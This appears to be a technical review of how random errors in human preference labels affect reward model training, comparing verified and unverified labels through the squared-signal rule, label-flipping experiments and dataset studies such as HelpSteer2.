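At e = 25%, the majority label from three votes is wrong 15.6% of the time and costs three times as much as a single vote. The signal 1 − 2e rises from 0.5 to 0.69, so the majority label is worth (0.69/0.5)² ≈ 1.9 single votes. Using the three votes on three different pairs costs the same and is worth three single votes.

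Matching a verified label by majority vote takes even more quick labels. If nine raters are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong just under 5% of the time. By the squared rule, a verified label with that error rate is worth only a little over three quick labels on different pairs.

In this setting, extra votes on one pair are no better than labels on new pairs. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that three votes multiply the signal by 1 + 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. That is at most 1.5, but matching single labels on three separate pairs would take √3, about 1.73. They prove that, for large enough budgets, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better of two classifiers. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found the same. Their theorem covers comparing existing classifiers,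 not training one. For training, Heinecke and Reyzin compare the known guarantees for learning directly from single noisy labels with those for voting on every item until all the labels are almost certainly right. Both require a number of labels that grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², and voting needs slightly more.

Repetition pays when a new pair costs much more than a new label. Let ρ be the cost of preparing a pair divided by the cost of one quick label on it. A single label on a new pair then costs ρ + 1, and three votes on a new pair cost ρ + 3. By the squared rule, the three votes are the better buy if:

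(ρ + 3) / (ρ + 1) < (1 + 2e(1 − e))²

At a 25% error rate, this holds once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a quick label. At 10%, the threshold is about 4 times. A language model can cheaply write two answers to an existing prompt, so the preparation cost for most preference data is well below these thresholds. It may exceed them when specialists have to write the prompts.

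Sheng and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on twelve datasets, using simulated labels that were right 60% of the time. When an item cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per item produced more accurate classifiers than buying one did on eleven of the datasets, and the two tied on the other.

In some of their tests, relabeling existing items worked better than labeling new ones even when new items were free, which the squared rule would not predict. This happened with 60% correct labels and 100 examples to start from, but with 80% correct labels and 50 examples, adding new ones worked better. Their classifiers were decision trees, which may be more prone than other methods to fitting individual wrong labels. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study that reached the opposite conclusion for fine-tuning language models, which reward models typically are, with realistic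 errors.

If a developer does collect several votes, spreading them evenly is wasteful. Sheng and colleagues got an average accuracy of 73.7% when every example received the same number of votes, and 79.5% when extra votes went to examples where both the existing votes and the trained models were uncertain.

A small amount of voting can also identify good raters. Heinecke and Reyzin propose labeling a few items by majority vote, scoring each rater against the results, and having the best raters label the remaining items once each. Suppose half of the raters are wrong 10% of the time and the other half 40%. A label from a randomly chosen rater is worth 0.25 of an error-free label, because the average error rate is 25%. A label from the better half is worth 0.64, about two and a half times as much for the same wage.

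### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If the developer knows the error rate, a change to the training loss can undo the shrinkage of the scores. Write L(recorded) for the ordinary loss on a label as the rater gave it, and L(reversed) for the loss if the label had named the other answer. The corrected loss is:

(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed), all divided by (1 − 2e)

Suppose the right label is A. The rater records A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the terms for B cancel and the terms for A add up to L(A) × ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e), which equals L(A). The corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on error-free ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to direct preference optimisation in 2024 under the name robust DPO, and it works the same way for reward models.

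However, the correction does not supply the missing information. In the first section's example of two scores one point apart, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for label A and 1.31 for label B, a difference of 1. At e = 25%, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81, a difference of 2, so each label moves the loss twice as much, whichever response the rater chose. Noise with twice the spread takes four times as many labels to average out, which is the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² again.

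The negative value reflects another weakness of the corrected loss, which is that it has no lower bound. As the gap in favour of the recorded answer grows, the ordinary loss levels off near zero, while the corrected loss keeps falling. A large model trained on one label per pair can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap in favour of every recorded choice, including the wrong ones.

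Wang and colleagues use a different correction that avoids this. With d for the score gap in favour of the recorded answer and a = e/(1 − e), their loss is:

−log((exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1))

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary log loss with p′ in place of p. The reward model learns the true gap d, and the formula accounts for the flips. When the model scores the answer that the label rejects five points higher than the other, the gradient of the ordinary loss is 99% of its maximum. With a 25% error rate, the gradient of Wang and colleagues' loss is about 1% of that maximum, because such a label is probably a mistake. The drawback is that a correct label will hardly change a model that is badly wrong.

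Developers rarely know the error rate, so Wang and colleagues treat the assumed rate, a, as a setting to tune. They prove that their loss still finds the right preference if the assumed rate is too high. But the proof assumes that each pair has one correct answer, which often isn't true for matters of taste. If people split 60 to 40 and nobody makes a mistake, assuming a 30% error rate would turn the split into 75 to 25, and assuming 40% would make it unanimous.

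In their experiments, a corrected loss recovered part of the performance lost to flipped labels. Each trained reward model picked the best of 20 answers from a starting model, and GPT-5 judged whether the pick was better than the starting model's default answer. On the Anthropic conversations, with a small Llama model, flipping an extra 40% of the labels cut the win rate from 80.0% to 69.7% with the ordinary loss and from 81.4% to 72.6% with the corrected one. The correction helped more on summaries of Reddit posts, where the win rate fell from 79.4% to 69.1% with the ordinary loss and from 82.8% to 77.5% with the corrected one. The drops that remain after correction are consistent with the squared rule, under which flipping 40% of the labels reduces the value of each label to a twenty-fifth.

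## How much random error do reward models tolerate in experiments?

Researchers test how much random error a model tolerates by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of preference labels, training on the result and measuring how much worse the model gets. Shen and colleagues call the datasets they tested "extremely noise invariant", while Gao and colleagues found their results "highly sensitive" to the error rate. These conclusions sound contradictory, but the two teams measured different things, and their labels had different numbers of errors to begin with.

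### Accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped

Shen and colleagues built reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them on four public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback, labeled by a language model; LMSYS, labeled by the votes of visitors to a chatbot comparison site; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30% of the training labels were flipped.

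| Training labels | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

These percentages look better than they are, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If peak accuracy is 70%, guessing already gets 71% of the peak. What matters is how much of the gain over guessing remains. With A for peak accuracy and s for the share of it that the model keeps:

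share of the gain kept = (sA − 50%) / (A − 50%)

If peak accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 90% of it scores 63%. It has lost 7 of the 20 points it had gained over guessing, or about a third. At the same peak, the best cell in the table, 95.4%, would mean losing 16% of that gain, and the worst, 78.9%, would mean losing about three quarters.

A peak accuracy of 70% is realistic. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models from two small Gemma models on 40,000 or 400,000 labels. The models scored 69 to 77% on held-out pairs from the same source. At those peaks, a model that keeps 90% of its peak accuracy loses 28 to 36% of its gain over chance (50%).

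Shen and colleagues also explain that accuracy falls so slowly because flipped labels push the model's predicted probabilities toward 50% but move few of them past it. The probabilities moved toward 50% faster on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than on the other two datasets, and the researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more errors from the start. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because the flips made the overconfident model less confident. But a model that always answers "50%" has no such gap, so a developer can't use this measure to judge whether labels are good.

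### What a small drop in accuracy hides

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on all of HH-RLHF, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) with 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels flipped. At 50%, DeBERTa's accuracy fell 17.4 points to chance, so it must have started near 67%.

The table also gives the value of the remaining labels under the squared rule, and the average loss in accuracy for each halving of that value.

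| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the gain over guessing lost | Unflipped labels that would be worth as much | Accuracy lost per halving (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% | 102,900 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% | 57,900 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 25,700 | 1.7 |

The last column is nearly constant, as expected if flipping labels has the same effect as losing them at the rate the rule predicts. Three rows from one small model are weak evidence, but the size of the loss is also plausible, since Shen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.1 points per doubling for a dataset of summary comparisons.

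Developers can run the same check on their own data without buying any labels. Flipping a random 15% of the labels should hurt the reward model about as much as discarding half of them, since (1 − 2 × 0.15)² = 0.49. If the two experiments give very different results, the squared rule does not fit that dataset well.

The scores changed much more than the accuracy did. Wu measured the average margin, which is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and fitted a curve to estimate the share of flipped labels at which it halves. This was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's figure fits the Bradley-Terry calculation, in which small margins halve at 25% and large ones earlier. Gemma's figure is higher than the calculation allows, but it is probably less precise than it looks, because it comes from three training runs per setting and a curve with no measurement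 between 30 and 50%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Halving the margin therefore doesn't necessarily make the model half as useful. A lower penalty in policy optimisation can make up for gaps that shrink uniformly, but not for pairs whose order reverses.

Wu also found that with 10% of labels flipped, the reward model picked a different answer from the model trained on clean labels in 11.3% of test pairs, although accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy fell so little because the changes nearly cancelled out. In about 6.1% of pairs the model stopped agreeing with the test label, and in about 5.2% it started to. With 30% flipped, it changed its pick in 20.4% of pairs. Some of these changes would happen anyway, since two training runs on identical labels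 also differ on close pairs. Even so, a developer who looks only at accuracy will miss most of the difference between the two models.

Random errors in labels can also leave a reward model with a consistent bias. Here, the flips made the model depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With half the labels flipped, longer answers still tended to rank higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), although the labels no longer favoured any kind of answer.

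To test how flipped labels affect the answers users get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the answer each corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored it with the clean reward model. Choosing answers with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while choosing with the model trained on half-flipped labels raised it by practically nothing. The corrupted models' own scores for their chosen answers still rose as the number of answers grew, which is bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest among any 32 of them. A developer therefore can't tell from a reward model's rising score whether its labels are any good.

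### Errors in the labels before any flipping

The percentages in these two experiments count only the errors that the researchers added, but HH-RLHF already had some. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, and Wu estimates from this that 10 to 15% of the original labels were wrong. The disagreement formula from the section on costs would give about 24% if every disagreement were a mistake, but some disagreements surely come from differences in taste.

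If a share e₀ of the labels is wrong and the researcher flips a random share s, the total error rate is:

total error rate = e₀ + s − 2e₀s

If a share e₀ of the labels is already wrong and an experiment flips a random share s, the total error rate is e₀ + s − 2e₀s. The last term is there because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 15% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10% brings the total to 22%, and flipping 30% brings it to 36%. The signal that remains is (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2s), so flipping reduces it by the same proportion whatever e₀ is. But two experiments that both report "30% noise" have different total error rates if one starts from clean labels and the other from HH-RLHF.

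The test labels also contain mistakes, which make every drop in accuracy look smaller. If a share e₀ of the test labels is wrong, a reward model that is right on a share A of pairs agrees with a share e₀ + (1 − 2e₀)A of the labels. With 15% errors in the test set, DeBERTa's measured accuracy of 67% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 74%, and the measured drop of 4.5 points corresponds to a true drop of 6.4 points. With 25% errors, the true drop would be 9 points.

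Raters are unlikely to catch such errors themselves, even when asked to explain their choices. Wu hired 50 people online to compare pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of these, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked why they preferred it. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases. In 42 others, they gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. One participant, who had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

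Psychologists call this choice blindness. A real rater who clicks the wrong button would usually still have both answers on screen, so raters may miss a smaller share of their slips in normal labeling. Still, the result suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that the label is right.

### Win rates of the trained model

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of existing errors by training a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treating its preferences as correct. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers, the reward model labeled them, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the language model on the labeled pairs with direct preference optimisation. The win rate is the share of new prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. They did this for summaries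 of Reddit posts and for the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data.

Below a 30% error rate, each increase of ten percentage points in error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% error, where the win rate stayed above one half, but it did harm at 50%.

The squared rule gives a curve of this shape. Raising the error rate from zero to 10% reduces the labels' value by 36%, or about 0.6 halvings. Going from 10 to 20% reduces it by another 0.8 halvings, and going from 20 to 30% by 1.2. The value halves twice between 30 and 40%, and twice more between 40 and 45%.

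The teams agree about the error rate at which performance starts to suffer. Shen and colleagues saw performance hold up until they had flipped 30 to 40% of labels. If 15% of their labels were already wrong, the total error rate at that point was 36 to 43%, which is about where the win rate begins to fall steeply. The "robust" and "sensitive" conclusions describe different ranges of error rates on the same curve.

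Accuracy and win rate also measure different things. Accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher, and many test pairs are clear enough that the model still ranks them correctly despite a lot of noise. Win rate depends on a whole training run, in which small errors in the reward signal add up over many answers. It is closer to what a developer cares about, but harder to compare across studies because it depends on the starting model, the strength of the penalty and the judge.

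Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but neither helped in general. Removing doubtful labels helped in some cases. When the errors fell mostly on close pairs, keeping only pairs on which the large reward model was at least 80% confident improved the results at every error rate, even though it removed more than half the data. By the squared rule, giving up half the labels is worth it if it cuts the error rate from 30% to below about 22%. When the errors were spread evenly, removing pairs left the error rate unchanged and didn't help. A 99% threshold hurt in every case because it left too few pairs.

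Developers have no perfect judge to tell them which pairs are doubtful, so the benefit in practice would be smaller.

### Errors that fall on close pairs

Real raters probably make most of their mistakes when two answers are almost equally good. Gao and colleagues compared three patterns of error. One flipped every label with the same probability, one made mistakes more likely the closer the two scores were, and one added a random amount to each score before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm.

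Wu got a different result from a harsher test that flipped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models. DeBERTa changed its pick in 40% of test pairs, twice as many as with random flips at the same rate.

The two results are compatible because the experiments flipped labels differently. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a label on a close pair was still at least as likely to be right as wrong, so the labels on such pairs favoured the better answer on balance. In Wu's, every label on a close pair was wrong, so adding more of them could only train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. The errors of quick raters who merely find close pairs difficult resemble those in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

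Wu also found that flipping every label in the 30% of pairs with the largest margins did little more damage than random flips, changing 23% of picks. Wu attributes this to close pairs driving most of the learning. But under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label on a clear pair pushes the scores harder than a wrong label on a close one, so one would expect these flips to be at least as harmful. Until someone repeats this experiment, developers should be careful about assuming that mistakes on clear pairs are harmless.

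### Better labels against more labels

Sun and colleagues came close to testing the tradeoff directly by varying both label quality and quantity in the same setup. They treated published reward models as perfect judges and had simulated raters label pairs of answers, with more mistakes on pairs close in quality. In one series of runs, they kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the error rate from 5 to 38%. In the other, they kept rater accuracy constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the perfect judge measured the improvement over the base model.

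If the score differences follow a bell curve, the fixed accuracy in the second series means that roughly 30% of the labels are wrong. The squared rule then puts both series on one scale. The values are approximate because the rule assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled.

| Labels | Error rate | Error-free labels that would be worth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5% | 32,400 |
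| 40,000 | 30% | 6,400 |
| 40,000 | 38% | 2,300 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 30% | 800 |

By this estimate, raising the error rate from 30% to 38% is equivalent to losing almost two thirds of the labels, and cutting it from 30% to 5% is equivalent to having five times as many. But 5,000 perfect labels are less useful than 40,000 labels with 30% errors, so verification would not be worthwhile if a verified label cost eight times as much as an unverified one.

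The experiment also combined four dataset sizes with six levels of rater accuracy, so a developer could compare, for example, 5,000 accurate labels with 40,000 poor ones without relying on the rule. Sun and colleagues estimate that repeating all of their more than 12,000 runs takes about 50 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores. The runs are this fast because the reward models are small networks that take a fixed numerical summary of each answer as input, which is also the main reason to doubt that the results carry over to full-size reward models.

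In the two series, the standard Bradley-Terry model did better than one that looks at each answer separately and learns to predict whether it won or lost, as long as fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the second model's performance fell less, and it also improved more consistently as labels were added. Developers who buy verified labels therefore have little reason to change the training method, but those who buy unverified labels should try both.

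Duan and colleagues provide a second comparison, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained on 40,000 labels with 10 to 40% flipped, and separately on 1,000 to 20,000 labels with no added flips. In each case they compared a standard reward model with their own design, which computes the score from many features and pushes most of their weights toward zero. This makes the model less able to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

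On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, one proposed design did as well with 1,000 labels as the standard model did with 20,000. With 40% of 40,000 labels flipped, it performed about as well as the standard model did with 10 to 20% flipped.

These two results agree if flipping labels has the same effect as having fewer of them. By the squared rule, 40,000 labels with 40% flipped are equivalent to 1,600 unflipped labels. With 10 to 20% flipped, they are equivalent to between 14,400 and 25,600. So in the flipping experiment, the new design did about as well with the equivalent of 1,600 unflipped labels as the standard model did with roughly 20,000, nearly the same ratio as in the experiment on dataset size. The comparison is rough, since "about as well" covers a range of scores, and the researchers were testing their own method. Still, it suggests that a better training method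 can help more than any realistic change in how a developer buys labels.

### Do larger reward models tolerate more errors?

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more error, because Gemma's margin held up under more error than DeBERTa's. But the two models also differ in design and training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The results of Shen and colleagues show no such trend. Llama2-7B tolerated the least error on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, and across the four datasets it kept an average of 88% of its peak accuracy, compared with 93% for the model with 350 million parameters.

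The chat version of Llama2-7B, which has the same number of parameters, kept 92% on average. Its developers had already trained it on human preferences, including part of HH-RLHF, so it probably relied less on the new labels and was hurt less by errors in them.

Both 2026 label-flipping experiments used models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, while Wu says production reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion or more. A developer working at that scale would do better to flip some labels and retrain their own reward model than to rely on a tolerance figure measured on a small one.

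## How much does a reward model gain from more labels?

Under the squared rule, random errors act like missing labels, so the harm they do depends on how much accuracy the missing labels would have added. A learning curve, which plots a reward model's accuracy against its number of training labels, shows this gain. The curve rises quickly at first, then so slowly that researchers report the gain from doubling the whole dataset.

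### Points per doubling

Shen and colleagues cite two early results. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries and estimated that each doubling of the labels added about 1.1 points of accuracy, up to 65,000 labels. When Meta built Llama 2 in 2023, its reward model's accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples. The two results are compatible because accuracy can keep rising while each label adds less. Going from 65,000 labels to 2.9 million takes about five and a half doublings. If each doubling still added 1.1 points, the extra 2.8 million labels would add about six points, or roughly one point per 470,000 labels.

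Shen and colleagues plotted their own learning curves for the four datasets from their flipping experiments, which range from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Reward models gained the most on SafeRLHF, an average of 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data depending on the model, and needed at least half of the data to reach 95% of their final accuracy. On HH-RLHF, they needed only 10 to 25% of the data to reach that level. If final accuracy there was about 70%, the remaining 2 to 3.3 doublings added at most 3.5 points in total, or an average of at most 1.1 to 1.8 points each. As in the flipping experiments, errors in the test labels make the measured gains smaller than the true ones.

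On RewardBench, whose tasks differ from the training data, a larger dataset often didn't help and sometimes hurt. The source of the labels mattered more. At every size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, SafeRLHF for safety and HH-RLHF for reasoning. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 SafeRLHF examples beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, but this can't be true of every task, since HH-RLHF was always best for reasoning. The result supports choosing relevant data more than it shows that little data is needed.

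*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) covers the widest range of dataset sizes, using a simulation in which a published reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and scored the picks with the large model. The best score each reward model could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, while a straight line explained 57.1%.

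On that curve, going from 50,000 to 100,000 labels adds about a tenth of the total gain between 600 and 300,000, while going from 600 to 1,200 adds 13% with only 600 more labels. The curve kept its shape when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels. This is expected under the squared rule, because dividing the number of labels by a constant only shifts a logarithmic curve sideways.

### Why the curve flattens

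Aouad and colleagues explain the shape as a selection problem, with a large pool of possible answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each comparison gives information about at most two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M. Without information about the other answers, the policy can at most pick the best of those 2M. On average, the best of 100 random answers is 2.51σ better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ better, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85σ better. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

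Let p be the chance that an answer in the pool suits a given prompt, and K the limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The gain over the starting policy is then at most:

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1% and K is not the limit, 50,000 labels allow a gain of up to 3.72σ and 100,000 labels up to 3.90σ. The same ceiling applies to labels with random errors. If K is smaller than the logarithm, more labels don't raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the number of labels. Doubling the labels justifies raising K by only about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

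This model assumes that the policy can't apply what it learns about one answer to similar ones. Real reward models generalise, so the formula is not a strict limit for them. The experiments still produced the same curve, although they used labels from a model instead of people and did not train a policy.

### What the same money buys in checking

Suppose doubling the number of labels adds one point of accuracy and an unverified label costs $1. The next point then costs $5,000 for a developer with 5,000 labels, $50,000 for one with 50,000, and $500,000 for one with 500,000.

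Verified labels have diminishing returns too, because they move the reward model along the same curve as unverified labels. Suppose a developer has 50,000 unverified labels and another $50,000 to spend. That buys 50,000 more unverified labels or, at a cost ratio of 10, 5,000 verified labels on new pairs. The table uses the squared rule and assumes that 5% of verified labels are wrong and that training weights each label according to its reliability.

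| Error rate of unverified labels | Value of the first 50,000, in error-free labels | Gain from 50,000 more unverified labels | Gain from 5,000 verified labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12,500 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 35% | 4,500 | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

The better purchase changes at an error rate between 35% and 40%, as in the break-even table for a cost ratio of 10. The flattening curve doesn't move that point, but it makes the choice matter less. At an error rate of 25%, the developer loses 0.6 points by making the wrong purchase. Rechecking 5,000 of the existing pairs would be worth slightly less than labeling new ones, about 0.3 points at that error rate, because each verified label would replace one the developer already had.

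So a flat learning curve is not a reason to verify labels unless it is flat because raters make the same mistakes, a possibility this calculation leaves out.

### Ten thousand careful pairs

The best-known evidence for small, careful datasets comes from Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The annotation vendor had at least two people review each rating and removed annotators whose ratings often differed from the others'. The researchers and the vendor discarded about half of the ratings, so the dataset cost much more than its size suggests.

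Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and improved the reviews. Dropping the answers with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791.

This process was careful, but it does not make the labels verified. Under the guidelines, annotators should lower the correctness rating for false information and can mark themselves as unsure if they cannot verify a key claim, but they don't have to open a source. Dropping disputed answers raised agreement but did not correct any ratings.

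The researchers trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older public datasets. The table gives the share of RewardBench tasks in which each reward model scored the better answer higher.

| Training data | Size | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | over 10,000 conversation trees | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
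| HH-RLHF | over 160,000 pairs | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | over 37,000 rated answers | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 66.1% |

The reward model trained on HH-RLHF, which has fifteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, did better on ordinary chat, where one answer is good and the other is bad. The HelpSteer2 model had its biggest lead on hard chat, where both answers are good but one is better.

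Wang, Dong and colleagues credit both the quality of the dataset and the training method. Their reward model learns to predict the five ratings, which contain more information than a record of which answer people preferred. For example, it can learn to distinguish length from helpfulness because people rated the two separately.

### What else differed

The comparison with HH-RLHF changes too many things to show that careful labels beat many labels. Most of HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models than the 2022 models that produced HH-RLHF's, and the prompts differ too. The researchers also combined the five predicted ratings into one score, using weights chosen by search, apparently on RewardBench itself, that include a deduction for verbosity.

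The original HelpSteer is a closer match, since it used the same five ratings but only one annotator per answer. Its score was more than 22 points lower. But its answers also came from a single older model and average about 500 characters instead of 1,500. Most of its prompts were business tasks based on a supplied document, such as summarising it, while HelpSteer2 relies on questions that people had asked ChatGPT.

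RewardBench is also a flawed measure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that in its maths tasks the right answers are formatted differently from the wrong ones, and that GPT-4 decided which answer was right in some of the hard chat tasks. Using GPT-4's judgements favours reward models trained on its labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on data that GPT-4 generated had scored 90.8%, two points above the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2.

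Wang, Zeng and colleagues avoided several of these problems by training one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on different parts of their HelpSteer3-Preference dataset and testing it on two newer benchmarks. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons. The vendors required degrees or relevant work experience for the science and code parts, and fluency for the multilingual part. The guidelines encouraged annotators to check claims with a web search and banned AI tools. This makes the dataset the closest of the HelpSteer datasets to a verified one, although the guidelines don't show how many annotators searched.

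| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Science part | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| General part | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Code part | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |

A reward model trained on fewer than 5,000 science comparisons did as well as one trained on all 40,476, and a model trained on only the multilingual comparisons did best on RM-Bench. These counts include ties, which the researchers left out of training. The raters worked under nearly the same rules throughout, so differences in how carefully they labeled can't explain much of this. The multilingual model did well largely because answer length influenced it less. When the wrong answer was long and the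 right one short, it picked the right one 78.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on the three English parts.

Those benchmark scores did not predict which reward model would train the best chatbot. Training against the multilingual reward model raised a chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, from 62.4 to 69.8. The English one raised it to 87.0, and an older reward model that scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7. The multilingual model had the highest RM-Bench score of the three but produced the smallest gain. A language model judges Arena Hard, so some of the gap may come from that judge's bias toward certain styles.

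*Skywork-Reward-V2* is evidence for selecting data carefully, but not for using small datasets. It reports that no reward model trained on one of the popular public preference datasets, or on all of them combined, beat the model trained on its curated mixture, which contained millions of pairs.

Choosing which pairs to keep can help even if nobody checks the labels. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept only pairs with a large, consistent reward gap between the answers, and got better reward models on three open-source models. Shen and colleagues used a cruder filter, keeping the pairs whose wording differed most. It helped their smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for those with a billion or more.

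### Labeling the same pairs both ways

To measure the effect of verification alone, a developer would have to keep the prompts, answers, base model and training method fixed and change only how people label. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for a different question, whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models. Its annotators both rated and compared the same answers. The best versions of the two methods scored 93.0% and 92.7% on RewardBench. Comparing datasets that also differed in everything else could easily have produced a gap of ten points or more.

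They also collected each kind of label in the form that training would use, because reward models trained on comparisons they derived from ratings had performed poorly. By the same reasoning, a study of verification would need labels from people who actually read quickly, because adding random errors to verified labels would miss any mistakes that quick readers share.

The experiment could start with 10,000 pairs whose answers contain facts to check. The developer would randomly assign raters to label either from reading alone or after checking the facts. The developer would then train the same model several times on 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 labels from each group and plot a learning curve for each group. If 2,500 verified labels produced the same accuracy as 10,000 unverified ones, each verified label would be worth four unverified ones. If a verified label cost ten times as much,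 the unverified labels would still be the better buy.

The test labels need checking too, because otherwise a reward model would score higher for repeating the mistakes of quick readers. If the two reward models disagree on 11% of test pairs, as Wu's did after 10% of the labels were flipped, reliably detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 9,000 test pairs. Raters need to check only the roughly 1,000 pairs on which the models disagree, because the others don't affect the difference.

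At two minutes for a quick label and 20 for a verified one, labeling the training pairs both ways would take about 3,700 hours, and checking the test pairs would take another 330. At $50 an hour, the experiment would cost roughly $200,000, which is a lot for an academic group but little for a company that buys labels by the million. Testing for a two-point difference would cut the number of test pairs to a quarter, but it would save little because most of the money goes into verifying the training labels.

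### Stronger starting models

Shen and colleagues found that their larger models gained less from each doubling of the labels on all four datasets. A model learns a lot about language and facts in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to teach it people's preferences among the things it can already recognise. In the learning theory above, this is like starting with fewer candidate models. Cutting the candidates from a million to a thousand reduces the number of labels that Angluin and Laird's formula requires by about 40%.

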